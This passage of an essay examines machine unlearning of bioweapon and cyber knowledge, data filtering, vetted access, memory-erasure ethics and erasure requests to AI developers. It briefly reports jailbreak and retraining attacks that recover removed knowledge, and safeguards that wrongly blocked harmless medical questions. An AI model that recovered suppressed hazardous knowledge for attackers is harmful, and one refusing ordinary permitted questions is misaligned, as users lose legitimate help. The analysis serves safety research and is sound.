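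The same paper introduced an unlearning method called CUT. It works on a model's *activations*, the numbers that the model computes on its way from a prompt to an answer. The researchers recorded the activations for a prompt such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and subtracted those for "You are an expert at bioterrorism". The difference, h, is a direction that leads from expert to novice. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

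L = ‖A(x) − (A₀(x) + c · h)‖² + α · ‖A(y) − A₀(y)‖²

Here x is a passage from the forget set and y is one from the retain set, which was Wikipedia text. A denotes the activations of the model in training and A₀ those of the original. The first term is the squared distance between the model's activations on a hazardous passage and the original activations shifted towards the novice by an amount c. The second term penalises any change on harmless text, and α sets its weight. Unlike gradient ascent, this method has a natural stopping point, because a distance cannot fall below zero.

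The researchers tried it on two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Percentage of correct answers | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| General knowledge | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Zephyr-7B lost little general knowledge overall and kept its college biology and computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security fell steeply. Li and colleagues concede that the method removed introductory knowledge of both subjects. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

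An automated jailbreak extracted an answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the altered model after 2,500. However, people with the weights could still teach the model the knowledge again, a weakness the method shares with other approximate methods. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding about a successor method, which pushes the model's activations towards random noise instead of towards those of a novice. Much of that method's effect seems to come from noise that the model adds when it detects a hazardous subject. If so, the knowledge is still there, and the method is closer to suppression than to forgetting.

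WMDP is still a standard test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with CUT's successor on Zephyr-7B and an even smaller model.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead kept dangerous material out of the training data. They searched the data for technical terms taken from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Documents containing at least two of the terms went to a small AI classifier, which judged whether they were actually about dangerous biology. This checking took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

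On questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach the knowledge back, with up to 10,000 training steps on some 300 million word fragments of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

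O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training text, since the WMDP material was expensive to produce.

The filter also caught a great deal of harmless text. The researchers looked at a random sample of what the milder version, with the classifier, had removed. It included:

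- a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease;
- a study of hepatitis B patients;
- a report on why the body rejects transplanted lungs;
- the Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics;
- a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic;
- an article on a basketball tournament that Covid had cut short.

They say that they preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better filters to make fewer mistakes.

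The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, but its tests could hardly have detected the loss that matters to Leila. Its general-knowledge score leaves out biology, and its separate biology score covers school and college level. The researchers excluded virology and medical genetics from both scores because these subjects overlap too much with the dangerous material, and Leila works in that overlap.

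The researchers also trained models on false biology, using documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. This did not help, and often made the filtered models better at the WMDP questions. The failure is welcome in one respect, because a model trained on false biology might also have misled medical students.

### Supplying the missing facts

A model can use information it never learned if a user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well on them when shown the summary of a scientific paper containing each answer. A safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the papers.

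In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even exact unlearning cannot keep a model from using the knowledge a developer wants to remove. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger, a user can describe a big striped cat, and the model will reason about tigers as well as before. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "striped", and the model would lose the concept of a zebra. Similarly, a model that has never encountered the word "bomb" but has learned chemistry could work out a recipe from a description of what a bomb does. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers still need to filter prompts and answers.

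This objection has less force than it seems to when the user is a beginner. A user who can supply the right papers already has them, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search engine gains little from a model that only searches for them. The larger danger is a model that can rebuild the missing knowledge from harmless parts. Barez and colleagues give the example of combining basic programming concepts to reconstruct an attack on a computer system. Removal will probably protect less as models get better at reasoning. The experiments with filtered data used small models whose general abilities were modest even before filtering.

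Removing dangerous knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may miss them in new code, or may write code that contains them. A hospital that used such a model to check its software would be easier to attack.

### Two decisions about publishing

The virologists and security engineers who would lose this knowledge have no say in its removal. Leila did not elect the developer, cannot appeal its decision, and may not know what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues report that several leading developers say they filter their training data, but none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues also withheld the set of documents they had removed.

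Governments and scientists have faced similar choices about human readers. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued under a law that treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is created. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, banned publication. He doubted that the article would serve as a do-it-yourself guide, but thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

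The ban lasted six months. In September another Madison newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, which contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No one is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from it, but that is weak evidence about the risks of publishing dangerous biology, because a virus copies itself and a hydrogen bomb requires materials that few states can produce.

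The second case concerned the mutations Leila wants to know about. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials intended to find a way to give the details to researchers who needed them.

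In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the two bird flu papers in full, partly because nobody could quickly set up a system for deciding who should see the withheld details. Supporters of publication also argued that people monitoring bird flu needed to know the mutations. In March, after reading revised manuscripts, the advisory board changed its mind and backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Both came out in full that year.

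O'Brien and colleagues quote a WMDP question about which mutations appeared consistently when H5N1 passed through the air between mammals. After months of public argument, the authorities allowed everyone to read the answer. A developer can now decide, without any argument, to keep that answer out of a model. The papers containing it are still in print, so the developer overrules the authorities' decision only for people who rely on the model.

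Developers have no duty to teach virology, just as a publisher may leave bomb-making out of an encyclopaedia, and a company that refused to take the risk would be acting more responsibly than one that ignored it. But the advisory board could reverse its advice partly because the details still existed. If Fouchier and Kawaoka had destroyed their notes in December, there would have been nothing to publish in June. Both disputes were also public, so the losing side knew what it had lost and could argue about it.

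### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic keeps dangerous knowledge in its strongest public model and controls who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Li and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2024, with an unlearned model for the public and the original for approved researchers, but Anthropic's version does not use unlearning.

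The history of these models shows the value of a safeguard that can be adjusted after release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, but went ahead with one less than three months later. At launch Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. In August it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a revision had cut these diversions by about 85%, so that people could again ask about their symptoms or lab results.

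If Anthropic had filtered biology out of the training data as crudely as *Deep Ignorance* did, it would have had to train the model again, at least on the missing material, to restore the lost knowledge. Rewriting the filter's rules alone would not have restored it.

Suppression still interferes with harmless tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a programmer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding test because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Suppression also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where a thief, a dishonest employee or an approved customer with bad intentions could use it, whereas erasure protects against all three.

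### The power of the vetter

Vetted access lets Leila get her answer if she qualifies. A large drug company has lawyers to fill in the forms and a name that Anthropic will recognise. A public laboratory in a poor country may have neither, although it may be closer to the next outbreak. The developer cannot easily tell a genuine researcher from a good impostor, so it has a reason to favour applicants it already knows. Over time, the approved organisations could pull ahead of everyone else in medicine and security for reasons that have little to do with merit.

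The vetter may also have interests of its own, and the kind of safeguards it builds against weapons can protect its business too. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to limit the model's usefulness for people developing rival frontier models. Unlike the limits on biology and cybersecurity, these would be invisible to users. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted the policy on his blog, thought it was the first time the company had announced such silent interventions. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A day later, Willison reported that the company had apologised after an outcry and would keep the limits but make them visible.

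Erasure avoids this favouritism because nobody holds a key, but it treats Leila like the attacker. The better choice depends on the kind of model and the kind of knowledge. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot vet users afterwards, and filtering is the only method here that has held up against serious attempts to undo it. Withholding knowledge from everyone, including people like Leila, seems justified for the small amount that could help somebody cause a pandemic. Cybersecurity is a harder case because defenders need the same knowledge every day, and Li and colleagues accept that removing it may harm defenders as much as attackers.

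If a model stays on the developer's own computers, a safeguard that the developer can lift does less damage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining this with filtering, by training a model without the dual-use papers and letting it search them in a separate database when a trusted user asks. The model's ability to learn from its prompt, which is a weakness in a downloadable model, would then be useful. Outsiders could also inspect the database, because it would be a list of documents rather than a pattern in billions of weights. A panel like the one that reviewed the H5N1 papers could ask why the article on combining antibiotics was on the list, and could hear from Leila if the developer turned her down.

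## Does consent make it acceptable to erase a memory?

Developers filter virology papers out of models without asking Leila, and regulators order Google to delist pages without asking the people who might have read them. Such removals would seem less troubling if the people who lost the information had agreed to it. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2004), directed by Michel Gondry and written by Charlie Kaufman, people agree to have their memories erased.

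In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a small company called Lacuna erases clients' memories of another person. Clementine has the company erase her memories of her boyfriend, Joel. When Joel finds out, he orders the same procedure. Technicians erase his memories overnight while he is unconscious, and as he relives the good ones he realises that he wants to keep them. The technicians can't tell that he has changed his mind, so they finish the procedure.

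Mary, Lacuna's receptionist, discovers that she once had an affair with its married founder, Dr Howard Mierzwiak, and that Lacuna erased her memories of it. She decides that Lacuna's work is wrong and returns the clients' files, including tapes on which they explain why they want to forget. Joel and Clementine, who have met again as strangers, listen to theirs and decide to try their relationship again.

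All three agreed to the procedure, unlike the characters in Orwell's and Ogawa's novels, who are forced to forget. Yet most viewers leave the film thinking that something went wrong, and philosophers have tried to explain what.

### Grau's argument against erasure

Philosopher Christopher Grau's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind and the Morality of Memory* (2006) starts with the case for erasure. Classical utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain. Lacuna, the memory-erasing company in the film, does badly by this standard, since secrets leak out and one technician uses Clementine's old keepsakes to seduce her. Grau asks about a version of the service that works perfectly. Painful memories often teach useful lessons, but some do far more harm than good, and their owners could learn the lesson another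 way. A utilitarian should approve of erasing those. If erasure were the most efficient way to increase happiness, utilitarianism would seem to require it even for people who refused. On this theory, consent matters only because ignoring it usually makes people unhappy.

Grau's first objection borrows from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined an *experience machine*. It stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. They want to do things, to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with reality. Grau describes Lacuna's procedure as the same machine in reverse, since it removes memories of real unpleasant experiences instead of adding pleasant experiences that never happened. Lacuna's clients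 also agree to forget that they made the choice, so if it was a mistake, they can't find out later.

A critic might ask why anyone should value a truth that only hurts. Grau admits that he can't prove the value of truth from anything more basic, but someone who values only pleasant feelings can't prove the value of those feelings either. Refusing erasure is therefore reasonable, though this doesn't show that a person who would rather have relief is making a mistake. Some people would happily plug into Nozick's machine.

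If Clementine wakes up cheerful and never learns of the erasure, it is hard to say how it has harmed her. Grau answers with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. Most people think this is bad for him even if he never finds out. The philosopher Steven Luper distinguishes harms that wound from harms that deprive, and Clementine's is the second kind, because she has lost the truth about part of her own life. But unlike Nagel's man, she chose what happened to her, and people may normally deprive themselves of good things, as a pianist does by giving up music.

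Grau draws on Immanuel Kant to argue that erasing a memory is wrong as well as unwise. Kant thought that persons have a dignity beyond any price, so it is wrong to treat anyone, including oneself, merely as a tool. He condemned suicide committed to escape misery for this reason. Grau argues that someone who erases a memory to feel better similarly treats her own mind as an object. He compares this to the film *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state conditions a young thug so that he can't commit violence, without persuading him that violence is wrong.

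Unlike the thug, who had the treatment forced on him, Clementine paid for hers. But Grau doubts that consent alone is enough to show respect for a person. He adds that the person who wakes up afterward may well not consent to the procedure, as Mary does not.

The Kantian argument seems too broad. People who take antidepressants also alter their minds chemically to feel better, and few would accuse them of lacking self-respect. Grau doesn't claim that Kant's views on such questions are clearly correct, and he accepts that erasure may sometimes be the lesser of two evils.

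### What Clementine owed Joel

Grau's last argument concerns the person who disappears from someone's memory. Joel is miserable when he learns what Clementine has done. Grau asks whether she would have wronged him if he had moved abroad and never found out. He thinks erasing someone differs in kind from burning their letters, though it might seem no worse. He imagines a drug that replaces all your memories of a former spouse with false and unflattering ones. Taking it would be unfair to the spouse, much as slander is. Erasing every memory of someone also gives you a false picture of your past, but by omission. Grau draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that morality begins with the effort to see other people as they are. He doesn't ask Clementine to like Joel or to remember him fondly.

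The comparison with slander is strained, since billions of people have no picture of Joel and none of them has wronged him. Something about his relationship with Clementine must make her case different. *Memory, desire, and value in Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Driver, 2009) explains the difference by what the forgotten person wants. According to Grau's *Introduction* to the book containing the essay, Driver imagines a skier whose accident erases all memory of his wife and children. His family can tell him every relevant fact about their life together, but he will know these facts only as he might know facts about a stranger. He can't get back the memories on which his particular attachment to them depended.

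His family lose something too, because they want him to remember them. Driver counts only desires that are connected to the rest of a person's life. You might briefly wish that a stranger on a train would remember you, but it does you little harm if he forgets. Joel's wish to be remembered by a woman he loved matters much more.

Driver says it would be "much too radical" to conclude that people should never erase a memory. She thinks the harm to Joel has to be weighed against Clementine's reasons. This is sensible, because giving the person forgotten a veto would be intolerable. A violent husband may badly want his former wife to remember him, and that desire may be closely connected to the rest of his life, but it should count for nothing against her wish to forget him.

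### Giving up control

*Blessed Are the Forgetful* (2017) quotes another philosopher who has written about the film, Thomas Wartenberg, who thinks it is a problem to "cede control over our minds to others" because we then have no means of getting it back. This explains what goes wrong for Joel during the erasure better than Grau's appeal to truth does. Joel still knows the truth about Clementine while the technicians are at work, but he can't make them stop. Surgical patients also give up control for a few hours, but they wake up knowing that they have had an operation and can complain if it went badly. Lacuna's clients can't complain, because they don't know that anything was done to them.

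*Blessed Are the Forgetful* disagrees with both Grau and Wartenberg. It reads the film as a *comedy of remarriage*, the philosopher Stanley Cavell's name for films in which a couple separate and then find each other again on better terms. Revisiting his memories during the procedure shows Joel that he wants to stay with Clementine. He can't move, but he resists in his mind and keeps one word, "Montauk", the place where he then meets her again. The tapes later give the couple the facts of their past without the anger. On this reading, the procedure increased Joel's self-knowledge and left him able to act.

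This describes the film well, but as a defence of erasure it relies on the machine failing and an employee taking the files. Joel could not have consented to either, since he paid to forget Clementine for good.

### Drugs that dull a memory

No doctor can yet do what Lacuna does. The closest thing is *memory dampening*, in which a drug reduces the distress that comes with a memory but leaves the facts in place. The best-known candidate is propranolol, a heart drug that blocks the stress hormones that strengthen emotional memories.

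*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, describes an early experiment by Larry Cahill and colleagues. They gave half the participants propranolol and the other half a placebo, then an hour later showed them a series of slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. Two weeks later, the placebo group remembered the tragic version in more detail than the dull one. The propranolol group did not, although they had found the tragic story just as sad as the placebo group did when they heard it.

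Roger Pitman and colleagues gave propranolol to emergency-room patients, mostly victims of car accidents, within six hours of the event and for ten days afterwards. A month later these patients had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than patients on a placebo. After three months the two groups had similar symptoms, but the propranolol group still had weaker physical reactions to reminders of the event. Other researchers have struggled to repeat such results.

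The Council imagined a man who sees a murder and immediately takes a more powerful drug so that the scene won't haunt him. Later, he might say, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." The Council feared that he would come to think of murder as more tolerable than it is.

The Council also identified a problem of timing that complicates consent. Joel knew how much his memories hurt before he went to Lacuna, but a crash victim has to decide within hours, possibly still in shock, whether to weaken a memory that might never have troubled her. Many people recover without treatment, and if she takes the drug and stays well, nobody will know whether she needed it. Even so, the Council expected such drugs to greatly help people with debilitating memories of trauma.

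Grau largely sides with the patients. In a postscript to his essay, he rejects the Council's suggestion that using such drugs means refusing to accept natural human limits. He also denies that a change in someone's identity is bad in itself, since people buy self-help books hoping for such a change. He thinks severe trauma can override the duty to remember, and that denying relief to someone so traumatized would be cruel. A drug that dulls a memory's emotion but leaves its facts intact may not threaten the truth at all.

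The American law professor Adam Kolber defends these drugs more broadly. In *Therapeutic Forgetting*, Kolber (2006) objects that the Council gives our natural abilities an undeserved privilege, and he claims a "freedom of memory" based on our interest in controlling our own minds. He imagines a planet, Dearth, whose inhabitants get over terrible events more easily than humans do. A drug that made their memories as upsetting as ours might give them a richer life, but Kolber thinks most people would agree that nobody should force them to take it. He therefore sees no good reason to stop a human from taking a pill that makes her more like them, and some humans are already that resilient by nature.

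Kolber accepts narrow restrictions, for instance when a memory is evidence of a crime. The bioethics news site BioEdge (2025) reports that he has since examined the legal barriers that might stop doctors from helping patients erase memories altogether.

Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, also leave the choice to the individual, provided that it does not harm others, or harm the individual in certain ways, and that the individual has no duty to keep the memory. Most of the hard cases depend on whether such a duty exists.

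*Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness* (Erler, 2022) goes furthest in defending erasure for people who are not ill. Erler discusses a young scientist who makes a serious error in a conference talk and can't answer the experts who point it out. Suppose that keeping the memory would drive him to do important work, while erasing it would let him live more calmly but achieve less. Erler thinks it would be best to keep the memory, but that the scientist would do nothing wrong by erasing it, because people are not obliged to make the best choice every time. Erler is more critical of a man who erases his memories of unprotected sex with strangers before looking for a serious partner, because he may put that partner's health at risk.

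Erler also suggests a compromise. Psychologists distinguish *episodic* memory, in which you recall an experience from the inside, from *semantic* memory, which is knowledge of facts. A doctor could remove the scientist's episodic memory of standing at the lectern but leave him the knowledge that the talk went badly. The scientist would probably suffer less and could still learn from the talk. Clementine could likewise have kept the knowledge that she once had an unhappy relationship with a man called Joel. *Memory Modification and Authenticity* takes a similar view, that erasing facts is especially worrying when they help to explain who a person is.

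### An earlier self and a later one

Mary agreed to the procedure and later condemned it. Grau treats her later judgement as a sign that Lacuna violated her. But regret doesn't normally cancel consent, and someone who regrets a tattoo still agreed to get it. Mary's later judgement also has a weakness, because she learns about the affair as news and no longer feels the pain that made her want to forget it. Her earlier decision had the opposite weakness, because she was in pain and had no distance from it.

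The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, whose essay Grau summarises in his introduction, makes a similar point about Joel. She distinguishes a "bitter" Joel just after the break-up, a "spotless" Joel who remembers nothing of the relationship, and a "sadder but wiser" Joel who has heard the tapes. She thinks the sadder but wiser Joel is best placed to decide whether to go back to Clementine. Bitter Joel remembers mainly the worst moments and the end, as people tend to. But if Clementine had abused him, his anger might have helped him see her clearly.

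If no single version of a person is always the best judge, letting one version make a permanent decision is dangerous. Joel chose to erase his memories while he was bitter, almost as soon as he heard what Clementine had done. A waiting period of a few months would have given him the chance to change his mind once he was calmer.

Lacuna's clients can never judge whether they were right to consent, because they don't remember consenting. This is why comparing Joel to Ulysses fails as a defence of Lacuna. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged for release while the Sirens sang. If Joel's pleas in the night were like that, perhaps the technicians would have been right to carry on even if they had heard him. But the sailors untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the island, and he could then remember his order and decide whether it had been wise.

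To keep them from reaching it, somebody has to deceive them permanently. Erler considers how a doctor might do this, for instance by telling the patient that a general anaesthetic caused the gap in her memory. He finds this ethically questionable even if she had clearly agreed to it beforehand. If she knows that something is missing, he expects her to ask sooner or later what it was. He thinks it would be wrong to legally force her friends to keep the secret, except perhaps in extreme cases, such as when someone deliberately sets out to trigger a patient's trauma. Clementine's friends, whom Lacuna asked never to mention Joel to her, had no say in taking on that burden.

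Clients could give much better consent if they still knew they had chosen to forget something and had the right to see their file. They could then change their minds, although they would get back only the facts. By this standard, Mary's remedy is too indiscriminate, because she sends the tapes to everyone, including people who may have erased an assault. Grau concedes in a footnote that Mary may need the patients' consent. If she had written to tell them that a file existed, they could have decided for themselves whether to see it.

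### Mary and her employer

Mierzwiak tells Mary that she wanted the procedure. That may be true, but he was her employer, her lover and her doctor, and he had a marriage to protect. Erasing her memory removed the main witness to his affair. The Council observed that perhaps nobody has a greater interest in blocking the memory of a wrong than the person who did it. It gave the example of an assailant who would like a drug to dull his victim's sense of having been wronged.

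In the film, the arrangement turns out badly for Mary. She goes on working for Mierzwiak and falls in love with him again, because Lacuna has erased the one memory that would have warned her. Driver cites this case when she says it is plainly immoral to take advantage of someone's memory loss. A doctor with no personal stake might have asked Mary whether she would rather change jobs.

Pressure can also be milder and come from several people at once. *Memory-Modulation* retells an example of Erler's about two women, Elisabeth and Sonya, whose classmates bullied them. Years later the classmates invite them to parties. Sonya goes happily, but Elisabeth feels that they owe her an apology first. She wishes she were more like Sonya, so she takes propranolol. She still remembers what happened but no longer resents it, and she can treat her old classmates as if she had forgiven them, although they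 have never apologised.

Nobody forced Elisabeth, and her life seems happier. But her classmates have also benefited without having to do anything, and if they or Sonya had been telling her for months to get over it, a doctor would have good reason to ask whose idea the drug was. The Council raised the same concern about employers, who might come to expect soldiers or emergency crews to take such a drug as part of the job. Zawadzki (2023) argues more generally that nobody can judge a case of memory modification without looking at the person's social setting.

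### When other people need the memory

Kolber imagines a bystander who is the only person to have seen a serial rapist's face. He thinks virtually everyone would agree that the bystander should keep the memory if it will help the police catch the man. If the only witness is the victim, he thinks we might expect her to wait an hour for a police artist before taking the drug, but he is much less sure that she should wait so long that it no longer works. He would handle such cases by adjusting the laws against destroying evidence, and he sees no need for a general ban.

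The Council raised the harder example of Holocaust survivors. It thought that a community has an obligation to remember such events and that this burden falls unfairly on those who lived through them, but it did not want to force anyone to bear the pain for the benefit of others. Kolber adds that keeping a memory out of respect for the dead means more if the person could have dulled it.

Choices that are harmless one at a time can still do damage when many people make them. Lavazza (2015), in *Erasing traumatic memories*, calls such results *composition effects*. He imagines a strongly patriarchal society in which most women suffer violence at home and a pill could erase their memories of it. Each woman who took the pill would feel better. But women sometimes rebel because their situation has become unbearable, and fewer would do so if they could take the pill. The abuse would then get worse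 for everyone, including the women who had taken it.

Lavazza concludes that society may sometimes limit an individual's freedom to forget. This conclusion is uncomfortable because abused women would have to suffer for the sake of reform when the police could arrest their husbands instead. For Holocaust survivors, he suggests a gentler approach of asking enough of them to volunteer to keep their memories.

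### When the person remembered makes the request

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Clementine chooses to erase her memories of Joel, and he has no say. Machine unlearning reverses these roles. When a person asks an AI developer to erase information about them, the person being forgotten makes the choice, and the public loses the knowledge without being asked.

| Case | Who chooses | Who loses knowledge | Who has no say |
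|---|---|---|---|
| Clementine forgets Joel | Clementine | Clementine | Joel |
| Dorian asks a developer to remove a false accusation | Dorian and the developer | The model's users, though what they lose is false | The users |
| The finance minister asks a developer to remove his repossession | The minister and the developer | Voters who use the model | The voters |
| A developer removes the bird flu mutations | The developer | Leila and other users | Leila and other users |

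Grau's arguments therefore apply to different people. Joel's complaint about misrepresentation doesn't apply to Dorian, who wants the model to forget the accusation, because it will then describe him more accurately. Murdoch's advice to see people as they are supports his request. But the loss of truth, which Clementine brought on herself, now falls on people who never agreed to it. A voter who asks the model about the minister and isn't told about the repossession suffers a harm she can't feel, like Nagel's betrayed man.

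The cobbler asked to be forgotten, so nobody is imposing it on her, as Caracalla imposed it on his brother Geta. But her request doesn't establish that other people can do without the information. It is a claim on them rather than consent, and whether they should accept it depends on the particular claim. If Basu is right that people have a duty to forget what they learned by violating someone's privacy, the public has no right to refuse in those cases, just as someone who has to return a stolen letter can't withhold consent. The voters have a much better case for refusing the minister.

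A private person can also point out that nobody asked her before training the model on her data, so it would be odd to require the public's agreement before removing it. This argument is strong for the cobbler but weak for the minister, because his public role gives voters a reason to know about him whether or not he consents.

The public could not consent in any case. A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, and asking them to vote on whether it should forget the cobbler's debt would reveal the debt to all of them. Somebody has to speak for the public, as Zittrain wanted publishers to do when search engines delist a page.

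The problems that weaken consent in the film also arise in erasure requests. At forty, the cobbler might ask a developer to make its model forget her debt, then at sixty publish a memoir about recovering from it. She is in a better position than Clementine because she remembers her request and can withdraw it. The developer can switch off a filter the same day, but if it retrained the model, she would have to wait for the next version, and the old newspaper would still have to be available. The methods that are easiest to reverse also leave the most information in the model, so a developer should explain this tradeoff to her before she chooses.

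Unequal power is harder for a developer to detect. Suppose that Mary had described the affair on a blog, that a language model had learned it, and that Mierzwiak persuaded her to ask for its removal. The request would come from her and concern her own data, so she would seem to be protecting her privacy, even though Mierzwiak would benefit most. A legal settlement that requires an employee to keep quiet about harassment could lead to the same kind of request. When the information describes harm done to the person making the request, a developer could at least ask her in private whether anyone else wants it removed.

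The information may also concern more than one person. If Daniel asks a developer to make a model forget the robbery, Ruth, the shop assistant he blinded in one eye, is in Joel's position. Her wish that people remember the attack is not a passing whim, since the trial report proved she told the truth, and by Driver's test its loss would harm her. This doesn't give her a veto over Daniel's request, but it is a good reason to ask her what she would lose. A developer that heard from her would be more likely to remove only Daniel's name.

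Lavazza's composition effects may be the easiest of these problems to overlook. Suppose a city once fined two hundred landlords for dangerous wiring, and each asks a developer to remove their old fine from its model. Every request looks reasonable because the fault was minor and the landlord has repaired it. Once all the fines are removed, a tenants' group can no longer learn from the model that the city had a wiring problem. A developer that judges requests one at a time would miss this. The developer could keep the total and remove the names, which resembles Erler's proposal to take away the experience and leave the fact.

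### The model's own consent

In these cases, nobody asks the model for its consent. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether its Claude models have *moral status*, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but did not commit to acting on those preferences.

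Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes the opposite view. In an August 2025 essay, he wrote that there is no evidence that today's systems are conscious and called work on model welfare premature and dangerous. He fears people will come to believe AI systems are conscious and will campaign for their rights.

If Suleyman is right, there is nobody to ask for consent. If Anthropic's uncertainty is justified, whether there is anybody to ask remains an open question. Even then, it seems doubtful that a developer would need a model's permission to remove the accusation against Dorian. Clementine lived through her time with Joel, and losing her memory of it cut her off from her own past. The model was not present when the forum posts were written. It holds a link between a name and a crime, which is closer to semantic than to episodic memory, and the nearest human equivalent to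 losing that link may be forgetting a stranger's telephone number.

Other changes might matter more if models did have interests. Altering how a model behaves in every conversation would change something more like its character than a fact it knows. Erasing the notes that some assistants keep about past conversations would be more like erasing memories of a life, although the notes are stored as text outside the model's weights.

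Even if a model's consent mattered, it would be very hard to obtain. The developer trains the model's answers and could train it to agree to erasure. Its agreement would be weaker evidence of consent than Mary's was, since Mierzwiak had not shaped everything she said. A refusal would be equally hard to interpret, because the model might be imitating people in its training data who object to erasure.

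Concern for the model could also conflict with Dorian's request. A developer that preserves the original weights for the model's sake also preserves the link between his name and the fraud. Weights that nobody uses would probably do him little harm, but the developer would still hold the accusation, and he would have to trust it never to run the old version again.

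## Must a model admit that it has been made to forget?

A developer cannot ask the public before it makes a model forget something, but it can tell people afterwards. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Lacuna's clients found out what they had lost only because Mary returned their files. Users of a language model have to rely mostly on its answers to questions about the missing material.

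Suppose a developer has made its model unlearn the finance minister's repossession, and a voter asks whether he ever lost a house to a bank. The answer could take one of four forms:

- "My developer removed information about this."
- "I don't know."
- "I can't discuss that."
- "No, he has lived in the same house since he was a student."

### Lying, misleading and withholding

Philosophers usually say that you lie if you state something you believe to be false, in most cases to deceive. You mislead if you give someone a false belief without saying anything false. The stock example is Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers met him on a river and, not recognising him, asked whether Athanasius was near. He truthfully answered that he was not far away, and they hurried on. You withhold if you keep something back, like a doctor who won't talk about another patient.

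The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is usually no more respectable than lying, since the deceiver is after the same result either way, though many people think it is. Withholding information is easier to defend because the other person ends up no worse informed than before. It becomes wrong when someone has a duty to speak, as when a seller knows that a car's brakes are failing.

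It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs, and so whether it can lie in this sense. But a company can lie through a machine. If an airline has nobody on duty and programs its phone line to announce that all operators are busy, the airline is lying, whether or not the recording can lie. So the honesty of the four answers depends on what the developer knows and what it did to the weights.

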